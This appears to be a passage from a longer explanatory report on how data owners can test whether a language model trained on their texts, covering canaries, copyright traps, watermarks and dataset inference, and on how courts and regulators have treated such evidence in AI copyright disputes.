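4. When a suspect model appears, compute its loss on all 1,000 strings and sort them from lowest to highest.

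If the canary ranks third, the false positive rate under the rank test described earlier is at most 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. The deposit prevents the publisher from waiting to see the ranking and then naming the top candidate as its canary. The publisher also has to disclose how many models it tested. If it tested 50 models that were not trained on its data, the chance that at least one would rank the canary in the top three could be as high as 15%.

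Several canaries together can reveal a weaker trace. The publisher could divide its reports into 20 groups and draw a separate canary for each group from a separate list. In a model that trained on none of them, each canary has at most an even chance of landing in the top half of its list. If 17 of the 20 do so, the probability of a result at least that good is

(1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 1,351 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0013

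None of the 17 has to rank near the top, but the publisher must count the three failures too.

To keep the canary from influencing other texts, Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a meaningless string in a web page's code, where hardly anyone except a crawler (a program that collects web pages) will read it. A positive result then shows that the developer trained on text containing the canary, either from the publisher's site or from a copy that preserved it. The publisher could also give each subscriber a different canary. The copies would then differ, as a file claim requires, and the canary could point to the account the text came from.

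### How many copies it takes

The 0.3% limits only the chance of a false accusation. The test's chance of detecting real training depends heavily on how often the canary occurs in the training data.

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, used a natural experiment to estimate how often a random string must occur in training data to be detectable. They studied BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, most of whose training data is public. That data includes hashes, which are random-looking strings that a program computes from a file. The researchers compared BLOOM's loss on these hashes with its loss on freshly generated strings of the same length. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times, at a false positive rate of about 5%. Some long hashes were detectable with far fewer copies. One that occurred 12 times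 had a loss ten standard deviations below the average for random strings. Two others occurred often but left weak traces, because their copies were concentrated in the same document.

Wei and colleagues also trained small models on data with planted strings. The strings became harder to detect with more training data and easier to detect with a larger model. When the data and the model grew together, by up to a factor of six, detection remained strong.

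Copyright traps apply an old mapmakers' trick to language models. A mapmaker would add a street that didn't exist, and its appearance on a rival's map gave the copying away. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, inserted made-up passages into books and had a model with 1.3 billion weights trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens that included them. Each trap went into a single book, up to 1,000 times, and the model went through the books twice. They then compared the model's loss on the traps with its loss on similar passages that they had kept out. These are the AUCs for their best test:

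| Trap length | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Traps with less predictable wording worked better. Among the longest and most repeated traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to about 0.8 for the least.

A thousand copies of a 100-token trap add 100,000 tokens, which would about double the length of the average book in the experiment. A novelist could hardly accept that, but a website can hide the text from its readers. Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that a widely used crawler collected it. Our publisher could also avoid concentrating the copies in one document by putting one in each of thousands of reports.

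The BLOOM result looks much better than the trap result, probably because BLOOM is over a hundred times larger and its hashes were mostly spread over many documents. The two studies also measured different things. An AUC of 0.748 doesn't give the error rate for a particular accusation, so an owner who uses traps should still choose each one at random and apply the rank test.

### Watermarks in the wording

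A watermark is a pattern in the wording of the text itself, whereas a canary is added alongside the text. In the usual method, a language model writes or rephrases the text. At each position, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green list" of, say, a quarter of the vocabulary, and the program raises the scores of the tokens on that list so that the model picks them more often. Readers notice little, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens and find that they make up far more than a quarter of the text.

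Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the watermark's bias toward green tokens. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama model on 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, some of them watermarked. They ran watermarked text through the model and checked whether its top prediction at each position was green. If the model had never trained on watermarked text, each prediction should have a 25% chance of being green.

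If 252,000 of a million predictions are green, the count is 4.6 standard deviations above the expected 250,000, with a standard deviation of 433. This would happen by chance about twice in a million tests. A bias of 0.2 percentage points would be too small to notice in any one answer. In the experiment, Sander and colleagues got a p-value below one in 100,000 when only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked. They counted each combination of a token and its preceding context only once and left out those the model could have copied from its input, because otherwise the p-values would be wrong. The test is much weaker when the investigator can see only the model's written answers.

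One data owner's texts would make up much less than 5% of a large pre-training collection. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) notes that detection depends on this share, the strength of the watermark and the size of the model. The method therefore works better for a chatbot developer whose rival fine-tunes a model on the chatbot's answers than for a publisher whose reports are mixed into a general collection.

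The publisher would also have to let a language model rephrase its editors' work, which might alter clinical details. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) finds that the 25% assumption holds only if the rephrasing program applied the bias token by token. Otherwise, a model that was never trained on the text may predict too many green tokens if it tends to favour the same words as the model that did the rephrasing.

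Other marks change less of the text. Wei and colleagues randomly replaced letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets. The reader sees the same word, but the model receives rare tokens. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces the least predictable words in a sentence with even less predictable synonyms. This raised the AUC of membership tests, but the words are chosen by a rule rather than at random, so the method doesn't come with a known false positive rate.

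All these tests work best with token probabilities. For services that hide them, *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes newer marks that an owner can check by prompting alone. For one type, the owner plants pairs of cues and replies in the documents, so that a model trained on those documents gives the reply when someone types the cue.

### What happens when developers clean their data

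Developers remove duplicates, filter out low-quality text and sometimes rewrite documents before training. This affects the marks differently:

| Mark | Removing duplicates | Filtering | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | May remove repeated copies of a long string | Removes it if the filter targets hidden or garbled text | Removes it |
| Copyright trap | May remove repeated copies, unless they vary | Had no effect with the filters tested | Removes or changes it |
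| Lookalike letters | Little effect | Removes them if the filter restores ordinary letters | Removes them |
| Green-list watermark | Little effect | Little effect | Weakens it |

The last column follows from how each mark works. The most common form of deduplication compares whole documents, so it does not remove traps, as Meeus and colleagues point out. Some developers also delete any run of 50 or more tokens that occurs elsewhere in the data. Shilov and colleagues designed their varied copies to avoid this deletion. In a 100-token trap, four evenly spaced changes per copy were enough, compared with eight randomly placed ones.

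A developer who knows about a mark can look for it, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that both of their marks can be removed. Removing a mark makes the test miss training that did use the data, but it doesn't increase the risk of a false accusation.

### Pooling weak scores over a whole dataset

Owners who planted nothing can try dataset inference, which compares the published texts with unpublished ones from the same source. Maini, Jia and colleagues, in *LLM Dataset Inference*, proceed as follows:

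1. Collect a suspect set, which the developer may have used, and a comparison set, which it certainly didn't. Divide each set in two.
2. For every text in the first halves, compute 52 membership scores, including versions of loss, Zlib and Min-K%. Find the weighted sum of these scores that best separates the two sets.
3. Apply the same weighted sum to the second halves and test whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain.

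Suppose training lowers the combined score by a tenth of a standard deviation. On single texts this gives an AUC of only 0.53. But with 1,000 texts in each set, the averages differ by 2.2 standard errors, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time.

Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models and The Pile, whose creators had set aside a random part of each source. With 1,000 texts per set, the largest Pythia model gave p-values of about 0.01 or lower for all 20 sources. When they compared two groups of unused texts, the p-value was never below 0.58. Some other ways of handling extreme scores produced false positives at their threshold of 0.1, so an investigator should settle such choices in advance.

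Pooling also magnifies a difference in subject or style between the two sets, and the result looks exactly like evidence of training.

Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, showed how easily dataset inference can give a false positive. They shuffled 1,400 posts by one blogger and fine-tuned a model on 450 of them. They then ran dataset inference on two groups of the remaining posts. All five versions of the test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on one of the groups, with p-values of 0.002 or less. A classifier could barely tell the groups apart by their text (AUC 0.52 to 0.59).

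The researchers blame differences in topic between posts, and the gap grew when they took more passages from each post. Passages from the same post share a topic, so the test was probably counting related passages as independent evidence. Comparing whole posts would avoid this mistake but leave far fewer data points. For future reports, the publisher could prepare similar cases in pairs and flip a coin to decide which of each pair to publish, as in Banaei and colleagues' experiment. It would have to keep the other reports private for years.

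Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, found the same weakness with standard test questions. They used the official test portions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, as comparison sets for the training portions. OLMo 2 had trained on neither portion, but dataset inference wrongly flagged the training portions of both benchmarks for all three model sizes. It also failed to detect training in all seven medical models that had trained on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Across 335 evaluations of three methods, only 201 results were correct.

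### Generating the missing comparison texts

Owners who have no comparable unpublished texts might be able to generate some with a language model, but simple paraphrasing doesn't work. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the blog posts, a classifier could tell the originals from the paraphrases with an AUC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover".

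To solve this, they cut the posts into short passages, fine-tuned a generator on some of them, and had it complete the openings of the others. They then compared the real endings with the generated ones, which a classifier could hardly tell apart (AUC 0.52). To allow for the remaining difference, they trained one classifier on the text alone and another on the text plus the suspect model's membership scores. If the second does significantly better, the scores contain information that the wording doesn't explain.

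At a threshold of 0.05, this method gave the right answer for the blog and for both the used and unused parts of 16 sources in The Pile. But four of the 16 unused sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so the 0.1 threshold that Maini and colleagues had used would have wrongly counted them as used.

The generator also needs a lot of text. When Zarzecki and colleagues trained it on only 2,000 documents per source, the method detected none of 16 cases of real training and wrongly flagged four of 16 unused sets. When they used texts from the original researchers' generator, which had trained on nearly all of each source, the method detected seven of the 16 cases and wrongly flagged none of the unused sets. Our publisher's 40,000 reports might be enough to train a decent generator, but that would need testing on a model with known training data.

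Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, try to estimate what share of a collection a developer used. They generate an altered version of every image to serve as a non-member. They also compress and reconstruct the originals with the same software, so that both sets contain the same artificial traces. If a share π of the originals was in the training data, their scores should follow

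distribution for all originals = π × distribution for members + (1 − π) × distribution for non-members

The generated images supply the non-member distribution, and the method estimates π from what that distribution can't explain. For one image generator, the estimates were off by 0.058 on average. Łapacz and colleagues tested only image generators, and they left out the case that would matter to an innocent defendant, in which the developer had used none of the images.

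### Labels that the developer adds

A developer can build a record of data sources into the model. In *DEBUGLM* (March 2026), Mo, Liu and colleagues assign a label to each dataset used after pre-training. They train the model on every example in two forms, one ordinary and one with a debugging marker before the question and the dataset's label after the answer. When a developer puts the marker in front of a new question, the model adds a label to its answer.

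In tests with five datasets and two models with 8 billion weights each, the label was correct for about 96% of new questions. A separate small classifier was correct for about 98%, so the answers' subject and style were enough to identify most of their sources. The labels remained accurate when the model could answer only with a single letter, which gave the outside methods almost no information to use. But every test question came from one of the labelled datasets. A correct label shows that the model can match a question to a dataset, but doesn't show that the dataset caused the answer.

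The developer's own engineers can rely on such labels because they know what they labelled, but a publisher that distrusts the developer shouldn't, since the developer could label the case reports as ordinary web text or leave them unlabelled. Mo and colleagues also warn that someone could fine-tune a model to give false labels. An auditor who had supervised the training could rely on the labels, but would already know which datasets went in. The method also can't add labels to a model retroactively.

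### Data that is already public

The publisher can add canaries to its existing pages now, but not to copies that a developer has already collected. A later positive result would show that the developer used a copy made after the canaries were added.

The publisher may also have marked its reports by accident. If its software gave every report a random identifier, and the publisher can show how the software drew them, it can rank the real identifiers against alternatives, as Wei and colleagues did with hashes. But people may have copied an identifier into citations, and then a good rank would support only a source claim.

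The order of the reports could serve the same purpose. Wei and colleagues describe a test by Yonatan Oren and others for datasets whose owners shuffled them before release. It checks whether the model gives a higher probability to the published order than to other random orders, much as the lineage tests use the order of training. The test wouldn't work for an alphabetical or chronological list, because a model could give that order a higher probability without having trained on the list.

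If the publisher has neither random identifiers nor a shuffled order, it can still try to extract distinctive passages from the model, or ask a court to order a search of the company's training data.

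## What evidence of training have courts and regulators relied on?

Courts have relied mostly on developers' records and admissions. In one German case, judges relied on song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. None of the leading rulings depended on a membership inference test.

More than a hundred pending lawsuits accuse AI developers of infringing copyright, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, and most of them challenge training. Whether the developer trained on a work is only one of the questions these cases can raise. If the publisher sued over its case reports, a court might have to decide:

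1. Did the company copy the reports to train its model?
2. How did the company obtain them?
3. Do the model's weights contain a copy of them?
4. Do the model's answers infringe the publisher's copyright?

Membership inference is relevant to the first question, and download logs and invoices are relevant to the second. Extraction can help with the third, and it also helps with the fourth if ordinary users could get the same text. Even if the publisher proves that the company copied its reports, an American company can still plead fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

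### Records and admissions

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of Claude over its use of their books. Anthropic had bought and scanned printed books and had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. Ertan and colleagues point out that Judge William Alsup, in his June 2025 ruling, relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of how the model behaved.

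How Anthropic obtained the books decided much of the case. Judge Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies was not (Courtney Batliner, *Major Publishers Challenge AI Training Practices in Landmark Copyright Suit Against Meta*, 2026). In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book. A book qualified only if it was in one of two pirate collections that Anthropic had downloaded, so the parties could check eligibility against lists of files without testing Claude. Those lists were evidence for a file claim, which a model's weights can rarely support.

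*Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same month, shows that failing to extract a book from a model does not prove the model wasn't trained on it. Meta had trained its Llama models on the plaintiffs' books, including *Sandman Slim*, but experts could not get Llama to produce more than about 50 words from any of them. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had presented "no meaningful evidence" that Llama's output would dilute the market for their books, and he suggested that authors with better evidence might win.

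Five publishers and the novelist Scott Turow, who sued Meta in May 2026, are now trying to supply that evidence. Several of the publishers sell journals or textbooks, so their position is close to our publisher's. According to Batliner, they allege that Meta took more than 267 terabytes of material from pirate sites, masked its internet addresses while doing so, and removed copyright notices from the works to hide where they came from. Meta can contest these allegations. If they are true, Meta also removed some of the text that could distinguish one copy of a work from another, which would make the publishers depend even more on Meta's records.

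### Comparing the training files with the originals

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* contains the most careful comparison of texts in any of these cases. The texts came from the training material, so nobody had to infer anything from the model. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. Ross, a start-up, built a competing search engine that used AI to find relevant passages in existing opinions and did not generate text.

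In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes how Ross made its training data. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. The memo writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions.

A question that resembles a headnote doesn't by itself prove copying, because both may follow the wording of the opinion, which anyone may use. The useful comparison therefore included the opinion as well. Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions, while those questions differed significantly from the underlying opinions. Stephanos Bibas, the trial judge, reviewed these headnotes himself and concluded that any reasonable juror would have to find that the contractor had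 copied 2,243 of them.

The opinion is like a null hypothesis because it shows what a question might look like if its writer had never seen the headnote. If our publisher obtained the company's training files, it could similarly compare a suspicious passage with its own commentary and with other journals' reports of the patient's history.

In 2023 Bibas had largely refused to decide the copyright claims without a trial. In his 2025 District of Delaware opinion, he wrote that he had since studied the material more closely and that his earlier ruling "had not gone far enough". The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit quotes him as calling the resemblance "strong circumstantial evidence of actual copying". He thought he needed no expert to judge how similar the texts were, since he used Westlaw headnotes himself, but a judge can't assess a membership score in this way.

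On appeal, Ross no longer disputed that the contractor had copied headnotes or that Ross was responsible for the copying. On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair, because it had used them for a very similar purpose in order to compete with Westlaw. Faisal (2026), in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*, calls this the first appeals court ruling on fair use in AI training. On December 2, the court refused to rehear the case, and Ross's lawyers say they will ask the Supreme Court to take it. The appeals judges emphasised that this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect other parties to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

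### Inspecting the training data

Most plaintiffs start without the developer's training files. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long parts of its articles. OpenAI responded that the prompts used to get such output misused the model, a response Saha and colleagues also mention. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed the newspaper's claim about infringing outputs to go ahead. At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would support a claim if true, so the ruling does not establish what OpenAI trained on.

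American lawsuits include discovery, in which each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers and experts search its training data on two virtual machines, which are isolated computing environments. In a November 2024 letter to the court, the lawyers wrote that they had spent over 150 hours searching when OpenAI engineers erased the results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names. The lawyers said this meant they could no longer use the data to show where OpenAI had used the newspaper's articles to build its models. OpenAI disputed their account.

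Finding an article on a developer's computer proves that the developer had a copy, but not that a particular model trained on it. The article might have been in a collection that the developer downloaded and then filtered out. To prove training, the investigator also needs records that connect the file to the data for that model, such as file names, processing logs and the settings of the training run.

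The newspaper also sought evidence about outputs. In January 2026 Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. These conversations could show how often ordinary users receive copied text, which laboratory extraction cannot. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* notes that researchers have hardly studied how often this happens.

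### Song lyrics in Munich and photographs in London

In November 2025, two European courts a week apart gave opposite answers to the question of whether a model's weights contain copies.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's answers and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics and that the answers also infringed copyright. A model's behaviour mattered more in this ruling than in any of the others. OpenAI's appeal was pending in mid-2026.

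In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Stability AI accepted that it had used at least some of Getty's photographs to train the model. But Getty had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and it dropped that part of its claim during the trial. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this because the model's weights did not store the photographs. She accepted that a single training image has only a limited effect on the weights. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal.

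Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because some versions of the model had generated images with its watermark. A generated watermark is good evidence that the developer trained on pictures with that mark. It can't identify the pictures or show whether the developer took them from Getty's website or from a blog, because a marked preview looks the same in both places. On the ladder of provenance claims, this evidence ranks close to the publisher's severity scale.

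The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they applied different laws to different kinds of model, and the Munich judges had the reproduced lyrics as evidence. Smith's decision also shows why the first and third questions must be kept separate, because a developer can admit training on a photograph and still win on whether the weights contain it.

### How easily must the text come out?

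American courts have not yet decided whether a model's weights can be a copy of memorised text. They have generally rejected the broader argument that a model is an infringing adaptation of everything it trained on. Under the Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which someone has "fixed" a work so that people can perceive or reproduce it, either directly or with a machine. A hard disk with an e-book on it clearly qualifies. A language model is a harder case because the same prompt may produce the book one time and something else the next.

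Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model contains a copy of any text it has memorised, provided that the probability of generating that text is "high enough to rule out coincidence". This threshold is fairly low, because a model is so unlikely to generate a particular passage it hasn't seen that one appearing once in a thousand attempts would easily pass.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, which Cooper wrote with the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, predicts that American courts will ask for more. (Lemley formerly represented AI companies in several of these lawsuits, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.) They expect a court to find a copy only if the work comes out with relatively little effort, and they distinguish three situations:

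- Llama 3.1 70B can produce the first *Harry Potter* novel from a short opening, with the same result every time. A court would probably call that a copy.
- Nobody has managed to extract *Sandman Slim* from the same model, even though Meta trained on it. There is no copy in any meaningful legal sense, at least as far as current methods can tell.
- Some works appear only after hundreds or thousands of varied attempts. Here the model probably holds a set of ingredients and not a copy.

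The third situation is the controversial one. Suppose a prompt produces the publisher's commentary once in 1,000 attempts and 999 other texts otherwise. The model could generate more different texts than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody would say it stores all 999 of those. Lemley and Cooper therefore doubt that it stores the one that happens to match.

They also give the best reply to their own argument. The commentary may have a probability of one in 1,000 while each of the other texts has a probability of one in 100 million. Another thousand attempts would probably produce the commentary again and 999 texts that nobody had seen before. Training has evidently made the commentary much more probable than the others. It may even be the most probable continuation, in which case a search for the most probable text could return it every time. The passage would then move from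 the third situation into the first because the investigator had changed methods.

Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that a model's legal status could therefore change when somebody invents a better way to extract text, even though the weights stay the same. That is normal for evidence but awkward for a definition of what the weights contain. Cooper and Grimmelmann's threshold depends less on the extraction method, but many more models would count as copies under it.

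*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), by Adi Haviv and four co-authors, argues that extraction does not necessarily show that the model contains a copy, because the result also depends on the prompt and on what the investigator already knows. Haviv and her co-authors compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a scan of someone's brain. Lemley and Cooper answer that a separate system draws the picture in the brain experiment, whereas in extraction the model under study generates the text itself. Their argument is stronger, provided the investigator has ruled out the prompt as the source of the text. But Lemley and Cooper are sympathetic to the other side on whether the law should consider text that no user ever sees, and they would prefer a rule based only on outputs.

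If a model's weights are a copy of the works it has memorised, a company that downloads an open model makes another copy of each of those works, even if nobody prompts the model to reproduce them. A court could order the company to destroy the model, and engineers have no reliable way to remove a single work from it. The developer might still escape liability if a judge finds fair use or considers a copy that users can't practically retrieve too trivial to matter.

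It is harder for the publisher to prove that the weights contain a copy of its commentary than to prove that the company trained on it. A court that found a copy would have to accept that the company had trained on that wording, or something very close to it, but it would learn almost nothing about whether the company used the reports if it found no copy.

### Would a judge admit a membership test?

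A party that wants to present a membership score in an American federal court needs an expert witness, and the judge must first decide whether the expert's method is reliable enough. The Supreme Court set out the main considerations in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993): whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other experts have reviewed it, its error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. Judges don't have to treat these as a checklist. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering the expert must show that the expert more likely than not used a reliable method and applied it reliably to the facts of the case.

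Here is how two of the methods described earlier would probably fare:

| Consideration | Membership score for an ordinary case report | Rank test on a canary |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Many tests on open models, few or none on the suspect model | Tests on open models, plus a mathematical proof |
| Error rate | Unknown for this report and this model | At most k/N if the draw was random |
| Standards | No agreed score, threshold or comparison texts | The owner can fix the list and the rule in advance |
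| Acceptance | Researchers disagree openly | Fewer objections, but little use in court |

The error rate is the weakest point. An expert could truthfully testify that a test had a false positive rate of 1% on a benchmark. The other side would ask whether the benchmark contained unpublished reports on rare diseases, whether the suspect model resembled the one in the experiment, and how many near-copies of the report were online. A court would need to know how often the test gives a positive result for models trained without that report, and nobody outside the company can measure this, as Zhang and colleagues argued.

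Ertan and colleagues raise a different objection, arguing that a method is unreliable under *Daubert* if paraphrasing can change its result. They describe a dispute between a prosecutor who presents a membership score, an accused developer who may have paraphrased the text before training, and a judge who can't see the training data. Their standard seems too strict, because paraphrasing undermines only negative results. A breath test that some drunk drivers can fool may still be good evidence against those who fail it. Their assumption that the judge can't see the data is also too pessimistic for cases like the *New York Times*'s, in which the court can let one side inspect the other's data.

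A judge may admit testimony that raises the probability from 10% to 47% and still find that the publisher has not proved its case.

The federal courts are also considering a rule for machine output submitted without an expert to explain it. In August 2025 the judiciary's rules committee published a draft Rule 707 and invited comments until February 2026. The rule would hold such evidence to the same reliability standards as expert testimony, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. If the publisher bought an auditing program and submitted a printout that read "87% likely to be in the training data" without an expert, it would still face questions about error rates. On the normal timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027, so for now judges have to apply the existing rules.

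### What developers have to disclose

Laws in California and the European Union now require developers to publish some information about their training data. According to PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026), the California law, in force since January 1, 2026, covers the sources of the data, when it was collected, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information. A publisher learns very little from a truthful "yes" about copyrighted material, because nearly every large text collection contains some.

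The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission provided a template in July 2025. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and list the internet domains from which they collected the most text (the top 10% for bigger companies). They don't have to list individual works. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply for those models.

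If the publisher finds its own domain on such a list, that is better evidence than most membership tests could give, because it comes from the developer. But the opening paragraphs are free, so the developer may have collected 40,000 of them and none of the commentaries. If the domain is missing, the developer could still have found complete reports on a pirate site, and the list would show that site's domain instead. The summary can support a claim about a source and help the publisher decide what to ask for in discovery, but it can't establish that a particular report was in the training data.

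### Who has to prove it?

Some legislators want to change who bears the burden of proof. Their proposals differ in what would trigger the change:

- In the United States, Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act would let copyright owners who believe in good faith that a developer used their work obtain a subpoena for its training records. If the developer failed to comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work.
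- In France, a bill that senators introduced in December 2025 would presume use as soon as some indication made it plausible. The indication could come from the way the developer built the system or from the system's output.
- In the European Parliament, a 2025 draft report by Axel Voss, a German member, proposed a presumption of use against developers that fail to meet their transparency duties. Reports of this kind can ask the Commission for legislation but don't create law.

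All three presumptions are rebuttable, so the developer could still prove that it had not used the work. Technical evidence would be most useful under the French version, because a publisher that can't prove training might well be able to show that it is plausible, for example with the severity scale and a few sentences that closely resemble its commentary. The developer would then bear the risk of error.

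This would be unfair to a developer that couldn't realistically prove its innocence. A search for a report's exact text can miss near-copies and translations. A small company that fine-tuned another developer's model may have no access to the original data. Legislators would have to specify what kind of search counts as a rebuttal, including how close a match it must look for.

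## What can go wrong when these inferences are used in disputes over proprietary data?

Researchers running an experiment know which texts the model trained on, but in a dispute each side chooses what to test and what to publish, and the accused usually holds the best evidence. Even a sound test can therefore lead to a false accusation or wrongly clear the accused. Most of the remedies require the parties to make commitments before anyone sees a result.

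### Testing until something turns up

Suppose the company never used the case reports, and the publisher's consultant tries twelve membership scores on the database, each with a false positive rate of 5%. If the scores' errors are independent, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A court that sees only the hit will assume it came from a single test with a 5% false positive rate.

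Test results can mislead a court even if nobody hides anything. If 200 publishers each run one test with a 1% false positive rate on a model whose developer used none of their data, about two will get a positive result. Those two will call their lawyers, and each can truthfully testify that it ran a single test, but the judge never hears about the other 198 tests.

A publisher can protect itself against chance hits by setting half of its reports aside. It tries different scores on the other half, picks one score and one threshold, deposits that choice with a notary, and runs the test once on the reports it set aside. In the example with twelve scores, the chance of a false accusation falls to 46% × 5%, or 2.3%. But if the reports differ from the comparison texts in date or subject, the second test will repeat the mistake. The 198 publishers that stayed silent will also go uncounted unless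 data owners register their tests before running them, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

An accused developer can expose a bad comparison by supplying its own. In the trial that Rezaei and Liu imagine, the developer can find or generate lookalikes of the flagged items without knowing which test the accuser used. Rezaei and Liu point out that DNA analysts already calculate the chance of a random match from gene frequencies in the relevant ethnic group. Similarly, the false positive rate for a report on a rare disease should come from other reports on rare diseases.

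One way to produce lookalikes is to alter an item that wasn't used in training until the model processes it almost exactly like a flagged one. This method is open to abuse, because a test that fails on items engineered to fool it may still work on ordinary text. A judge should therefore prefer natural lookalikes.

### When a weak test finds nothing

A developer, by contrast, may be tempted to commission a weak test and announce that an independent audit found no trace of the reports. If there was a 50% chance beforehand that the company used a report, a negative result on Banaei and colleagues' basic test, which detected only 3.8% of training-set members, lowers that chance to 49.3%. Zarzecki and colleagues' failed audits of seven medical models would have given the same false reassurance.

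The remedy is a positive control, in which the auditor runs the same test on texts that the developer admits using. These texts should be of the same kind as the disputed ones and repeated about as often in the training data. If the test finds 95 of 100 admitted medical papers, its failure to find the case reports is evidence that the model wasn't trained on them, but if it finds only 4, the failure is almost no evidence. The auditor should choose the admitted texts at random, because the developer could pick ones that are hard to detect.

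### A disputed enzyme

Outsiders can settle very little when the accused holds both the weights and the logs. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching a DNA database and found, in viruses that infect bacteria, a known type of enzyme next to a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool, but nobody knows yet what the new system does.

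Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had not yet published its findings. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which draws on reporting by the *New York Times*, says the team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared unpublished information with Claude. Mestre also kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He told the Anadolu news agency, in an interview printed in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), that extensions had given Claude access to project files on his Google Drive and to Slack messages. He said the two findings concerned the same genes in the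 same viruses.

Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this information. He did not accuse the company of taking it deliberately, and he accepted that he couldn't prove it had been used. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. Mestre's work was unpublished, so only the last two statements address his concern.

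The matching discovery is weak evidence that the model was trained on Mestre's drafts, because the pattern is in the DNA and anyone who looks in the right place can find it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the *New York Times* that "Many of us know about these systems." The agents also searched widely, collecting more than 200,000 enzymes of this type, picking out 3,500 candidate systems and writing reports on 20. A model that had never seen the drafts might well have reported the same pattern.

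Wording would be better evidence. Mestre has an advantage over our publisher because few other people had his drafts. If Claude could recite a long passage from one, the passage probably wouldn't have come from copies on the web. His team had also nicknamed the systems "jumbotrons". If Claude used that name unprompted, it would support at least a source claim, but only if that version of Claude was trained before newspapers printed the nickname. If Claude did neither, that would prove little.

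Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before the team shared its findings. If the older model found the same pattern, the discovery didn't require Mestre's information, though the newer model might still have trained on it. If the older model failed, that might be because it is less capable.

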